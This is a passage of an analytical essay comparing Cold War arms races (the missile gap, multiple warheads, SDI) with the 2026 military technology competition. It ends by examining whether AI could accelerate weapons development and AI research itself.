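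At first only aircraft could carry these weapons between continents, so the Soviet Union invested heavily in air defence. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–3–61* (1961), a declassified American document, describes 56 missile sites around Moscow, each with 60 launching positions. The Soviet Union had apparently designed these sites to counter the mass bombing raids of the late 1940s and early 1950s. But a few aircraft with nuclear weapons could do as much damage as a mass raid, so from 1957 the Soviet Union built a second system against small groups of bombers. By mid-1961 the second system had an estimated 350 to 400 sites with six launchers each. Neither system could stop a ballistic missile, which gave the United States another reason to build them.

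The hydrogen bomb also made long-range missiles more useful. Early missiles were inaccurate, but a miss of several kilometres mattered less with such a powerful warhead. The first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), the R-7, was enormous because its designers had to plan for a very heavy warhead. It flew successfully in August 1957, and on 4 October another R-7 put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit.

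The R-7's size made it a good space rocket but a poor weapon. American analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a smaller model. Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union could build an ICBM, but many Americans took it as evidence that the Soviets would soon have hundreds.

### The missile gap

In December 1957 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet ICBM programme had an extremely high priority and might even be a crash programme. They argued about this for years because they had very little information (CIA, 1975). U-2 spy planes photographed only parts of the Soviet Union and stopped flying over it in May 1960, after the Soviets shot one down.

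The table compares the agencies' 1960 forecasts with their September 1961 estimates. The earlier figures come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a top-secret memorandum, and the later ones from the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961).

| Who estimated, and when | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in 1961 | In mid-1963 |
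|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

Even the joint estimate was probably too high. Historians most often put the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1961 at four. The United States had many more, so the missile gap was in America's favour.

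The agencies' disagreements matched their interests. The Air Force, which operated the American ICBMs, gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. In September 1961, the Air Force argued, among other things, that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial missile force. But the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was exaggerating his strength, and most Soviet missiles could reach only Europe and other nearby regions. The joint estimate counted 250 to 300 launchers for these shorter-range missiles.

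Satellites did much to correct the mistake. The United States recovered its first film from a Corona spy satellite in August 1960, and a year later its analysts had identified three ICBM complexes under construction. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, also provided documents about problems in his country's missile programme. According to Weapons and Warfare, the official estimates changed slowly because this evidence contradicted so much of what analysts expected and they did not yet fully trust Penkovsky. The space race, which had grown out of the missile race, now gave the United States a reason to slow its missile programme.

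By then the United States had decided to build more missiles. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In March 1961, six months before the new estimate, he asked Congress to fund more submarines armed with Polaris missiles and to double production capacity for Minuteman, a new ICBM. The programme continued after the gap had disappeared, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris missiles. Total defence spending rose less sharply, from about $50 billion in fiscal year 1961 to about $53 billion in 1963, and part of the increase paid for reinforcements during a crisis over Berlin.

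Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. But in February 1961 he had told reporters that there was no missile gap, so false estimates of Soviet strength cannot fully explain the arsenal's size. The Air Force and its supporters in Congress wanted an even larger force, and McNamara also feared what Soviet factories could produce later.

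The United States had moved faster, partly because it believed it was behind, but its lead in ICBM numbers lasted less than ten years. The Soviet Union kept building after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 exposed its weakness. Office of the Historian documents put its force at 205 to 235 ICBM launchers in mid-1964, and by about 1970 it had more ICBMs than the United States.

Slow decision-making was not the main problem for American leaders in this case. According to the joint estimate of 1961, even the simpler Soviet ICBM sites took about two years to build, though practice might cut that to 18 months. With satellite photographs, a president could learn of a new site long before it was ready. Kennedy ordered more missiles before he had that information, although he would have lost little by waiting six months.

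### Missile defence and multiple warheads

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to build a missile defence around Moscow, which eventually had 64 interceptors. The United States could respond more cheaply by putting several warheads on each missile than by building more missiles. Such a missile carries its warheads into space and releases them one after another towards different targets. The defender then needs at least one interceptor for every warhead, even though the attacker has launched only one missile.

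The American Minuteman III, which entered service in 1970, carried three warheads. Twenty-two of them could launch 66 warheads, two more than the Moscow defences could have stopped even if every interceptor had hit. By 1975 the United States had 550 Minuteman IIIs, with 1,650 warheads in silos that would previously have held 550. Its new submarine missile, Poseidon, usually carried about ten. The Soviet Union deployed its own multiple-warhead missiles in the mid-1970s.

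Missile defence was one reason for this change. The United States also wanted to cover more targets without paying for more rockets, and it kept deploying multiple warheads after the 1972 agreements strictly limited defences. The large defence that the Soviet Union might build had mattered more than the small one it already had. New missiles take years to develop, so planners respond to what a rival might have by the time the missiles are ready.

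Multiple warheads then increased the demand for defences. A single missile could now threaten several silos, which made a first strike look more attractive, and by the late 1970s many American strategists feared that large Soviet missiles could destroy most American ICBMs on the ground. In March 1983 President Reagan announced SDI, a planned missile shield, to counter the Soviet missile threat. This is the clearest historical example of two arms races intensifying each other, although the step from multiple warheads to SDI took more than ten years and also had political causes.

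SDI in turn led Soviet engineers to design missiles that were harder to stop. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* describes a plan to give existing missiles several second stages, eight in one model and five to ten in another, so that an attack would present many targets soon after launch, before the warheads had separated. The Soviet Union never built this design, but it began work on Albatros, a missile with a gliding warhead, and tested the gliding vehicle twice in 1990. Russia tested the vehicle again in 2004 and presented it as part of its response to new American defences. This history is evidence that missile defence helped prompt the development of today's hypersonic gliders.

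### Did competition exhaust the Soviet Union?

According to a popular account of the end of the Cold War, the United States defeated the Soviet Union by competing on more fronts than the Soviets could afford. In the 1980s the United States was buying new missiles, bombers, ships and submarines while it worked on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* reports that Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, believes the programme played some role in the Soviet Union's dissolution.

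SDI could have exhausted the Soviet economy only if it made Moscow spend much more. Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, looked for such an increase in the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Communist Party adviser on the defence industry. He concludes that neither SDI nor the Soviet response substantially increased the military burden. In July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two large research programmes, one on ground-based missile defence and one on space weapons. Together they looked comparable to SDI, but most of the projects were older, and few of the new ones got beyond paper studies. The defence industry had even included the Mir space station in the package, probably to make its funding more secure.

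Soviet leaders soon found that they did not need to match SDI. A commission of scientists and officials advised them that prototypes of lasers and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000. By 1987 the defence industry had proposed cheaper countermeasures, such as decoys, engines that burned out sooner, and missiles that rotated so that a laser could not keep heating one spot. Podvig argues that these plans gave the leadership the confidence to stop insisting on limits to SDI. In December 1987 the Soviet Union signed the treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles. He also finds that moving money from military to civilian uses did not become prominent in internal discussions until about 1988, after the main decisions on SDI.

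Competition on many fronts probably weakened the Soviet Union slowly. American intelligence put Soviet military spending in the 1980s at roughly 15 percent of national output, more than twice the American share. Podvig agrees that this was a heavy burden and worried Soviet leaders. But it had built up over decades, and the economy also suffered from inefficient planning and, from 1986, a collapse in the price of oil. The evidence that a final American effort in the 1980s broke the Soviet Union is poor, although Kataev's papers are mainly about strategic weapons and do not show what it spent on tanks or the war in Afghanistan.

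The documents also show political leaders losing control of a weapons programme and then regaining it. In 1985 those who thought missile defences were dangerous had no alternative to offer, so the industry's proposals went through. One of these proposals sped up work on Skif, a satellite that would carry a laser for attacking other satellites. By early 1987 arms control had become a higher priority, and the government cancelled the experiments planned for Skif's first flight that resembled weapons tests. A software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit that May, and by September work on its successor had stopped. Leaders took about two years to change course, which was fast enough because no weapon was close to working.

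### Limits of the comparison

The two periods provide only a few cases, and these are not independent. Germany, or Prussia before it, took part in all three of Stevenson's land races. Two ended in war and one did not, but three cases are too few to show how much of the difference was due to Bismarck, French fortresses, or the quiet years in the Balkans that followed. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, warns that even this famous contest is a misleading prototype for modern arms races.

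Companies such as Krupp and Vickers built many of the weapons before 1914, but governments ordered them and parliaments had to approve the money. A government could therefore slow a race by ordering less, as Germany did at sea once it put its army first. Private companies pay for most AI development, so a government that cancelled its own AI projects would not stop them.

Warships and missile silos took years to build, and rivals could count them, which they cannot do with software. Even so, American forecasts of the Soviet missile force were many times too high until satellites photographed the sites.

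## The military technology races of 2026

In mid-2026 Celeste Wallander, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told Bloomberg that a "multidimensional" arms race was already under way, even if nobody had called it one. She added that the major powers must decide what to emphasize, according to Dagens PS's *Stormakterna slåss redan på framtidens slagfält* and the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

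Bloomberg put the cost of the new race at $2 trillion across three continents, Semafor reported in July. Bloomberg was probably counting whole defence budgets, since the American budget request of about $1.5 trillion and a high estimate of $500 billion for China add up to the same figure. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that world military spending came to $2,887 billion in 2025, according to Dagens PS's *20 000 miljarder kronor i kapprustningen om morgondagens krig*. Two trillion is 69 percent of that, which cannot all be a year's spending on new technology, because armed forces spend much of their money on wages, fuel and older equipment.

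World military spending rose by 2.9 percent after inflation in 2025, its eleventh annual rise in a row. SIPRI estimates that China spent $336 billion, 7.4 percent more than the year before. The gap between this estimate and the $500 billion estimate is almost as large as Russia's military budget, which tripled between 2022 and 2025 to about $176 billion.

The United States and China would not meet Wallace's test even if Congress granted the Pentagon's full request, because the test requires a 10 percent increase from both sides and China's is smaller. Congress had not granted the full request by mid-November, when the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pentagon’s $1.5 Trillion Ask* predicted that the fight over the money would intensify because the Democrats were about to take control of both chambers.

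Russia and the rest of Europe come closer to qualifying as an arms race. SIPRI reports that military spending in Europe rose 14 percent, to $864 billion, but its European total normally includes Russia and Ukraine. The International Institute for Strategic Studies puts the recent European increase at about 9 percent, according to Realtid's *Hypersoniska vapen*. Russia is also paying for a war, and Huntington's definition covers only arming in peacetime.

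### Who is ahead

No country leads in every domain, and some of the rankings rest on very little public evidence.

| Domain | Who is ahead, and by what measure | How sure this is |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces | The United States and Russia in warheads; China in rate of growth | Today's order is clear, but forecasts for China are less certain |
| Hypersonic missiles | China in the quality of its arsenal; Russia in combat use | Fairly sure for China; some Russian missiles may not deserve the name |
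| Missile defence | The United States in announced spending | Sure for money, unsure whether the planned shield would work |
| Space | No clear order; the United States, Russia and China can all attack satellites | Unsure, because states hide their weapons in orbit |
| Drones | Russia and Ukraine in combat experience | Fairly sure, but China has not used its newest systems in a war |
| Cyber operations | No reliable public measure | Very unsure |
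| Military AI | The United States in combat use; China in ties between laboratories and the armed forces | Unsure, because the two measures are so different |

### Nuclear forces

The United States expects China to have about 1,000 operational warheads by 2030 and perhaps 1,500 by 2035, up from roughly 200 in 2020, according to the Atlantic Council's *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence*. The 2035 figure is close to the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that New START allowed the United States and Russia each to have until the treaty expired in February 2026. China is also building hundreds of silos for intercontinental missiles.

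Because these silos can be photographed from space, the evidence is better than what analysts had during the missile gap. But the photographs cannot show how many silos will hold missiles or how many warheads each missile will carry, so the figure for 2035 is still partly a guess about China's intentions.

Russia and the United States are both modernising their nuclear forces. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, called the American programme the US military's most important initiative in *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby* (2026). Washington planned the programme in the early 2010s, when it assumed that China would keep a modest arsenal and that Russia was not an acute threat. China's buildup is now an argument for enlarging the programme, but it therefore wasn't the reason for starting it.

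### Hypersonic missiles and missile defence

The United States has no operational hypersonic weapons, as Cook (2026) reports in *How US hypersonic missile program compares to Russia, China as deal struck*. It led in hypersonic design in the early 2000s but then gave the work a low priority. The Army had planned to deploy its missile, Dark Eagle, by 2023. That year, the Air Force tried to cancel another missile, the Air-Launched Rapid Response Weapon, after several failed tests, but in October 2026 it ordered the weapon into production. Fulco puts the contract at $694 million in *US-China-Russia Hypersonic Weapons Race Accelerates*.

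The Pentagon wants about $38 billion for hypersonic programmes in fiscal year 2027, according to congressional research that Cook cites. It asked for $6.9 billion for research in 2025 and $3.9 billion in 2026, according to the conservative outlet Blaze Media's *Russia's and China's superweapons are stunning the world*. These figures may not be directly comparable, because the 2027 request may include production as well as research. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, expects hypersonic missiles to cost nearly $70 million each, about 17 times as much as a Tomahawk cruise missile.

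China already has the DF-17, a missile that carries a glide vehicle about 2,000 kilometres. In 2025 the Pentagon told Congress that China had the world's leading hypersonic arsenal. That judgement is more credible because it embarrasses the Pentagon, but it also helps the Pentagon ask for money.

Russia's lead is more doubtful. It has fired Kinzhal and Zircon missiles at Ukraine and describes both as hypersonic. Kinzhal is a modified ballistic missile launched from aircraft, and a Ukrainian Patriot crew shot one down in May 2023, according to N1's *Pet puta brže od zvuka*. Russia had presented Zircon as a cruise missile with an engine that keeps it at hypersonic speed, but in August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence published a report that raised doubts about this. According to *Russia's Zircon May Not Be A Hypersonic Cruise Missile After All* (Newdick, 2026), the report indicates that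 Zircon burns solid fuel, follows a partly ballistic path and reaches Mach 6.8 only for part of its flight. Ukraine has an interest in belittling Russian weapons, but it has also had wreckage to examine.

Russia's Avangard is a true glide vehicle that can carry a nuclear warhead between continents. Japan deployed its own glide weapon in March 2026, and France is developing a nuclear hypersonic missile for its Rafale aircraft.

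The main American defensive programme is Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield. Axios' *Future of Defense* (2025) put its cost at $175 billion, while a 2026 Bloomberg article suggested it could exceed $1 trillion. Congress has approved $23 billion, and the Pentagon wants another $17.5 billion, according to Polaris Market Research's *Golden Dome, Hypersonics & the AI Kill Chain*, a commercial source.

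America's existing defences may have weakened. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, estimates that the war against Iran used up half of the country's prewar stocks of interceptors such as Patriot and THAAD, according to the Hindustan Times' *Is America Still Capable of Enforcing the World Order?*. The Pentagon says claims of munitions shortages are false.

### Space

On 14 September 2026 the Secretary of the Air Force, Troy Meink, said that the United States had weapons in orbit that could defend its forces against hostile action. Moalem (2026), in *Spacepower without ownership*, calls this the first public confirmation by a Pentagon official. Meink did not say what the weapons were, how they worked or when the United States had put them there. His words could describe anything from a radio jammer to a satellite that destroys other satellites.

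The United States, China, Russia and India have all tested anti-satellite weapons. More recently, Chinese satellites have reportedly practised coordinated manoeuvres resembling dogfights, and a Russian spacecraft followed an American reconnaissance satellite for almost two years, according to Monocle's *Is it a bird?*. France is developing patrol satellites, Britain is buying sensors that detect laser threats, and Germany is building an encrypted military constellation.

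Russia depends less on satellites than the United States does, an important difference that a count of satellites or weapons would not show. Henry Boyd of the International Institute for Strategic Studies told Bloomberg that Russia is more likely to act as a spoiler in space. It gets little benefit from satellites, so it would gain more than its rivals if nobody could use them. US forces depend on space for much of what they do on Earth, and Novelly (2026), in *Space war looms*, describes the United States as unprepared for the consequences of a war in space. The United States could therefore lose the most in such a war even if it had the best satellites.

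### Drones and autonomous weapons

Russia and Ukraine have the most experience with drones, because they use them every day. Ukraine also uses ground robots to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, and has armed some of the robots with machine guns. Ukrainian companies are experimenting with swarms whose members would protect each other from jamming and interception.

The United States is moving from experimenting with military drones to producing them. In June 2026 Defense Tech and Acquisition's *Headlines* reported that American drone "wingmen", uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside piloted fighters, were entering large-scale production. In July it reported the first American use of explosive drone boats in combat, against Iran. *Military power rising as power of diplomacy falling* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth plans an "Autonomous Warfare Command".

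The United States and China are also working on drone swarms. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is developing containers that could launch and coordinate up to 500 aircraft. China has shown a comparable system called Atlas, built around a ground vehicle. A demonstration shows little about how a swarm would cope with jamming, and most drones still have a human operator. So the present race is mainly to make and use large numbers of drones, and autonomy is a smaller part of it.

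### Cyber operations and military AI

Cyber operations are the hardest domain to rank because they are secret. Scharre told Rodriguez that he expects this domain to adopt AI fastest, because its operations already take place on computers and do not depend on moving fuel or ammunition.

Hostile activity in a domain does not always provoke a public response. In 2025, the Trump administration held back from new sanctions or export controls over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting a trade truce, according to CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). It may have responded secretly.

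The United States has used AI to help plan air operations against Iran, but spending on military AI is still small. Nine AI firms had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for Pentagon work in the last fiscal year, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), or about 0.6 percent of a budget of nearly $1 trillion. This figure is a minimum, because the contracts allow much higher spending and the nine firms are only a small part of the industry. It is in the same range as Scharre's estimate of roughly 1 percent.

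Bloomberg attributes China's advantage to the close ties between its armed forces, companies and universities. Realtid contrasts this with the limits that some American AI companies set on military use, which led to a dispute over an Anthropic system during the conflict with Iran. Close ties make it easier for an army to get new technology, but they do not prove that Chinese officers use it well, and China has fought no recent war that could have shown whether they do. Russia seems to be behind both countries. Boyd reports clear concern in Moscow that American and Chinese weapons technology is superior.

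### Several AI races

Military AI is only one of the contests that people call the AI race. The historian Niall Ferguson distinguishes two others in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. He writes that both are barely under control, constrained only by money and physical limits. The two races overlap, but an American company can lose ground to another American company without changing the position of the United States.

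Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, describes China as racing on efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into machines such as robots. The American research organisation RAND has made the case for a long contest in which the spread of AI through an economy and its institutions matters most. Both accounts resemble Scharre's "adoption competition" more than a race to build the most capable model.

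Chan's description has an advantage over the broader idea of diffusion because it separates things a country can do well or badly independently of each other. Cheap, efficient models can help a country adopt AI widely, but they will not give it factories that can build robots. A country with excellent factories may still lack the chips to train the best models.

Chatham House, a British think tank, thinks that military demand for AI and governments' desire for their own technology could bring countries besides the United States and China into the race. This is more plausible for military adoption of AI than for the race between the leading laboratories, because a country can build useful military software without training a frontier model.

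These distinctions matter when judging whether "the AI race" speeds up other arms races. Faster competition between chatbot companies may have no military effect for years, while a modest improvement in software that analyses satellite images could immediately alarm a nuclear power.

### Reactions from one domain to another

Almost every domain grew in 2025 and 2026, but showing coupling requires evidence that a government expanded a programme because a rival advanced in a different field. An official justification is the best public evidence, although governments sometimes give the reason that will win the most votes.

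Golden Dome meets this standard. In April 2026 a witness told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) that the shield was a "necessary and pragmatic response" to ballistic, hypersonic and advanced cruise missiles. The shield would have several layers of defence in space, and in July 2025 the US Space Force asked companies for ideas about interceptors in orbit. Russian and Chinese missiles have given the United States a reason to put more weapons in space. Hypersonic missiles are only part of that reason, because the shield is also meant to stop older kinds of missile and accidental launches.

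American programmes have in turn influenced those of the country's competitors. William Freer of the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, told Cook that these competitors saw hypersonic weapons as a way to neutralise improvements in American defences. Russia's description of its glide vehicle supports this view. Cook also quotes a congressional analysis that attributes a different motive to China, the fear that American hypersonic weapons could destroy its nuclear forces and leadership in a surprise attack. That analysis is an American interpretation of Chinese thinking and cites no Chinese official.

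Missiles and missile defence are therefore the only pair of domains with good evidence of upward coupling in both directions, which the model in the second section requires for a runaway. They could be counted as one domain, since a defence and the weapon it is meant to stop always develop together. Even then, the American response has extended to space, a separate field with its own weapons and rivals.

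Some evidence suggests that missiles are also speeding up the development of military AI. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, told Bloomberg that the United States was experimenting with AI that connects sensors in space to missile defences on the ground. The aim is to decide on a response, and possibly stop an attack, faster than people could. Harrison does not speak for the government, so his account is weaker evidence than the official testimony on Golden Dome.

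Evidence that AI is speeding up the nuclear race is weaker still. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition* describes how AI-supported targeting could push states to expand their nuclear forces, but only as a possibility. The Atlantic Council lists among China's aims ensuring that its forces survive, countering American advantages and controlling escalation in a nuclear conflict, but China could have all three aims without fearing AI.

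Wars explain much of the remaining growth. Bloomberg attributes the spread of ballistic missiles to lessons from Ukraine and Iran, and to the end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, according to Political Wire's *a new global ballistic missile race has begun* (2026). From 1988 to 2019, that treaty barred Washington and Moscow from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In Europe, Russia's invasion of Ukraine led governments to buy more air defences, artillery and drones. An invasion on their own continent would have frightened them even if Russia's missiles had been old.

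The United States has also been replacing the weapons it fired. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) argues that the US arsenal is too depleted to deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan and calls for mass production of precision weapons. Replacement orders can look like an arms race in the budget figures even if they only restore stocks to their previous level.

An even simpler reason spending can rise in several domains together is that one request covers them all. In June 2026 President Trump asked Congress for an extra $87.6 billion, including $67.1 billion for the Pentagon to pay for rocket motors, guided bombs, hypersonic weapons, counter-drone systems and satellite networks, as Siegel reports in *Hypersonics, Satellites, Counter-Drone Tech Drive DoD's $87.6 Billion Budget Request*. The list does not show that any of these programmes caused another.

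The US military has had to set priorities among its weapons programmes. In 2023 the Air Force moved to drop one hypersonic weapon to concentrate on another, a cruise missile, and in 2024 the Navy cancelled a hypersonic anti-ship missile because of its cost. Both choices were within hypersonics, but a shortage of rocket motors could force choices between hypersonics and missile defence, because hypersonic gliders and interceptors both need the motors. More money would help only slowly. According to Harrison, Patriot and THAAD interceptors that the Pentagon orders now will not arrive by 2028.

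## Whether AI speeds up the other technologies

Some researchers expect AI to speed up technology in general, including weapons, even though Patriot interceptors take years to build, however good their guidance software is. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could fit a century of technological progress into a decade. At that pace, the first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. They consider such a speedup more likely than not if companies keep scaling up AI and nobody agrees to slow down.

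### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year worldwide, while AI research effort, measured as the number of people it would take to do the same research, grows about 25-fold. They get the 25-fold figure by multiplying two trends. Running a model of a given ability becomes about 10 times more efficient each year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. AI companies can therefore run about 25 times as many copies of an equally good model as they could a year earlier. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the true figure is probably higher, because companies can also use these gains to make each copy smarter.

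While AI does little of the world's research, even this growth has little effect on the total. Suppose people contribute 100 units of research effort and AI contributes one. A year later people contribute 104 and AI contributes 25, so the total has grown by 28 percent. After another year AI contributes 625, and the total is more than five times as large as the year before.

Technology would advance more slowly than research effort grows, because each discovery tends to make the next one harder to find and researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that total effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress. Simple arithmetic gives a similar number. At 4 percent a year, research effort grows about fiftyfold in a century. Doing the same work in ten years takes about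 ten times as many researchers at each stage, so effort would end the decade at about 500 times today's level.

They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort still grows fivefold a year once it has matched human effort, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. The conclusion can therefore hold even if the growth rates are far off. It depends more on whether AI can replace human researchers at all, and whether a shortage of thinking is what holds technology back.

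### Objections to the premises

Human research grows slowly worldwide on average, but growth rates vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that leading AI companies doubled or tripled their staff each year from 2023 to 2025. Part of AI's recent progress therefore came from hiring at a pace that cannot last, and AI will have to make up for slower hiring before it can speed up progress. Governments can also expand human research on a single weapon very quickly, as the United States did for the atomic bomb.

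The evidence for the 25-fold growth of AI research effort is stronger for abilities that models already have than for new ones. In late 2022, the model GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Less than three years later, a faster model that scored higher on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04. But competition can also lower prices, and cheap copies of an old model are a poor substitute for a researcher working at the frontier.

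Computing power may also grow more slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect limits such as electricity supply to constrain the largest training runs within a decade. Even the recent trend is uncertain. The estimate they use for annual growth in training computation between 2022 and 2024 has a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 11.8 times. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Slower growth in computing power could also slow the improvement of algorithms, because some new methods bring their full benefit only in very large training runs.

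The next premise is that AI research effort will match human effort, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect within two decades and perhaps within one. They point to a test of PhD-level science questions on which GPT-4 did little better than guessing, but the best models outscored experts eighteen months later. They accept that such tests do not measure long, complicated projects or knowledge that is hard to write down. These gaps matter because running more copies of a model helps only with work that the model can do. If it cannot identify promising lines of research, people will still have to choose them, however many copies are running.

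The last step in the argument, from research effort to technology, is the weakest one for weapons. Many fields need laboratory equipment, and some experiments, such as human drug trials, take a long time however well researchers plan them. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow ones in medicine. They add that researchers with almost unlimited help could design much better experiments and replace some of them with simulations. This is a reasonable defence of their claim about technology as a whole, but a navy that wants a new submarine gains little from faster average progress if most of it comes from fields such as mathematics.

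### Which weapons would speed up first

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research unevenly. The gains would come fastest in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where researchers can make progress by reasoning or simulation, and more slowly in high-energy physics and drug development, which require expensive or lengthy experiments.

AI could speed up the development of some weapons much more than others, because speeding up one part of a process can save no more time than that part used to take. In computing, this limit is called Amdahl's law. Suppose a missile takes ten years to reach service, two of them for design and analysis. If AI made that part instantaneous, the missile would still take eight years. If a cyber weapon takes ten weeks, nine of them for programming and analysis, making that part instantaneous would cut the time to one week.

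Applying this reasoning to the military domains gives a rough order, from fastest to slowest. The order is an inference from how people make and use these weapons, and nobody has measured it.

| Domain | What AI could speed up | What would still set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Finding flaws, writing and testing code | Getting into the target's network, defenders' repairs |
| Military AI | Analysing images, planning, simulation | Data from real operations, training of officers |
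| Drones | Navigation, coordination of swarms | Factories, trials against jamming |
| Space | Processing satellite data, planning manoeuvres | Building and launching satellites |
| Hypersonic missiles and missile defence | Simulating flight, guidance software | Flight tests, supply of rocket motors |
| Nuclear forces | Planning, searching for enemy launchers | Building warheads, silos and submarines |

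Drones come near the middle because an army can quickly load new navigation software onto aircraft it already owns, but replacing lost aircraft requires slower factory production. For hypersonic missiles, better simulation might prevent some test failures like those that led the US Air Force to try to cancel one of its weapons in 2023, but a military would still need to fly the missile before buying it in quantity.

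Official procedures can also delay a technology that already works. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the American drug regulator met to discuss Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the regulator had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Weapons programmes also face delays, such as waiting for Congress to approve funding.

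AI could eventually speed up factories too. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an "industrial explosion", in which robots build more robots, power plants and chip factories with little human labour. This is the most plausible way for AI to speed up production of every kind of weapon, but it requires robots that can do most skilled manual work. In 2025 they wrote that general-purpose robots in unfamiliar settings were about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person, but improving quickly.

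### Time horizons

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. The model may finish a 16-hour task much sooner than a person would, and it fails about half of the tasks of that length.

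In early 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse put the doubling time at roughly seven months, which means the horizon grows 3.3 times a year. By June 2026 Anthropic put it at about four months, or eightfold growth a year. The result for Mythos Preview was 16 hours, and a month of human work is about 160 hours. Models would take 23 months to make that tenfold increase at the older rate and about 13 months at the newer one.

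METR said 16 hours is the upper end of what it can measure without new tasks. If a model can do nearly all the longest tasks in a test, its time horizon could be only slightly longer than those tasks or many times longer. The trend is therefore least certain for the most capable models, which matter most in a race.

The tasks also differ from most military work because they are mainly well-defined problems in software and similar fields, with a clear way to check the answer. A 50 percent success rate may be quite useful to a programmer, who can discard a failed attempt and run the model again, but a commander cannot use a targeting system that is wrong half the time unless someone checks every result.

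### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies can measure more directly whether their models are helping to build the next ones. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its research and development is done by AI. The index runs from zero (no AI involvement) to five (full autonomy). At level four, AI "leads", meaning that it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the measurement is not independent.

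OpenAI's researchers have also come to rely on AI much more. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. The chart measures cost, and heavy use could include a lot of waste.

AI doing a larger share of the work does not necessarily mean faster progress. If researchers save an hour by handing a task to Claude and then spend that hour checking the result, the next model arrives no sooner. Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling of its own pace when METR began to investigate. In September the company published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Opus 5.5. In it, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

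In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a higher figure. Anthropic provided internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview its employees. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR said the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025, and attributed much of the increase to AI itself. Mowshowitz gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

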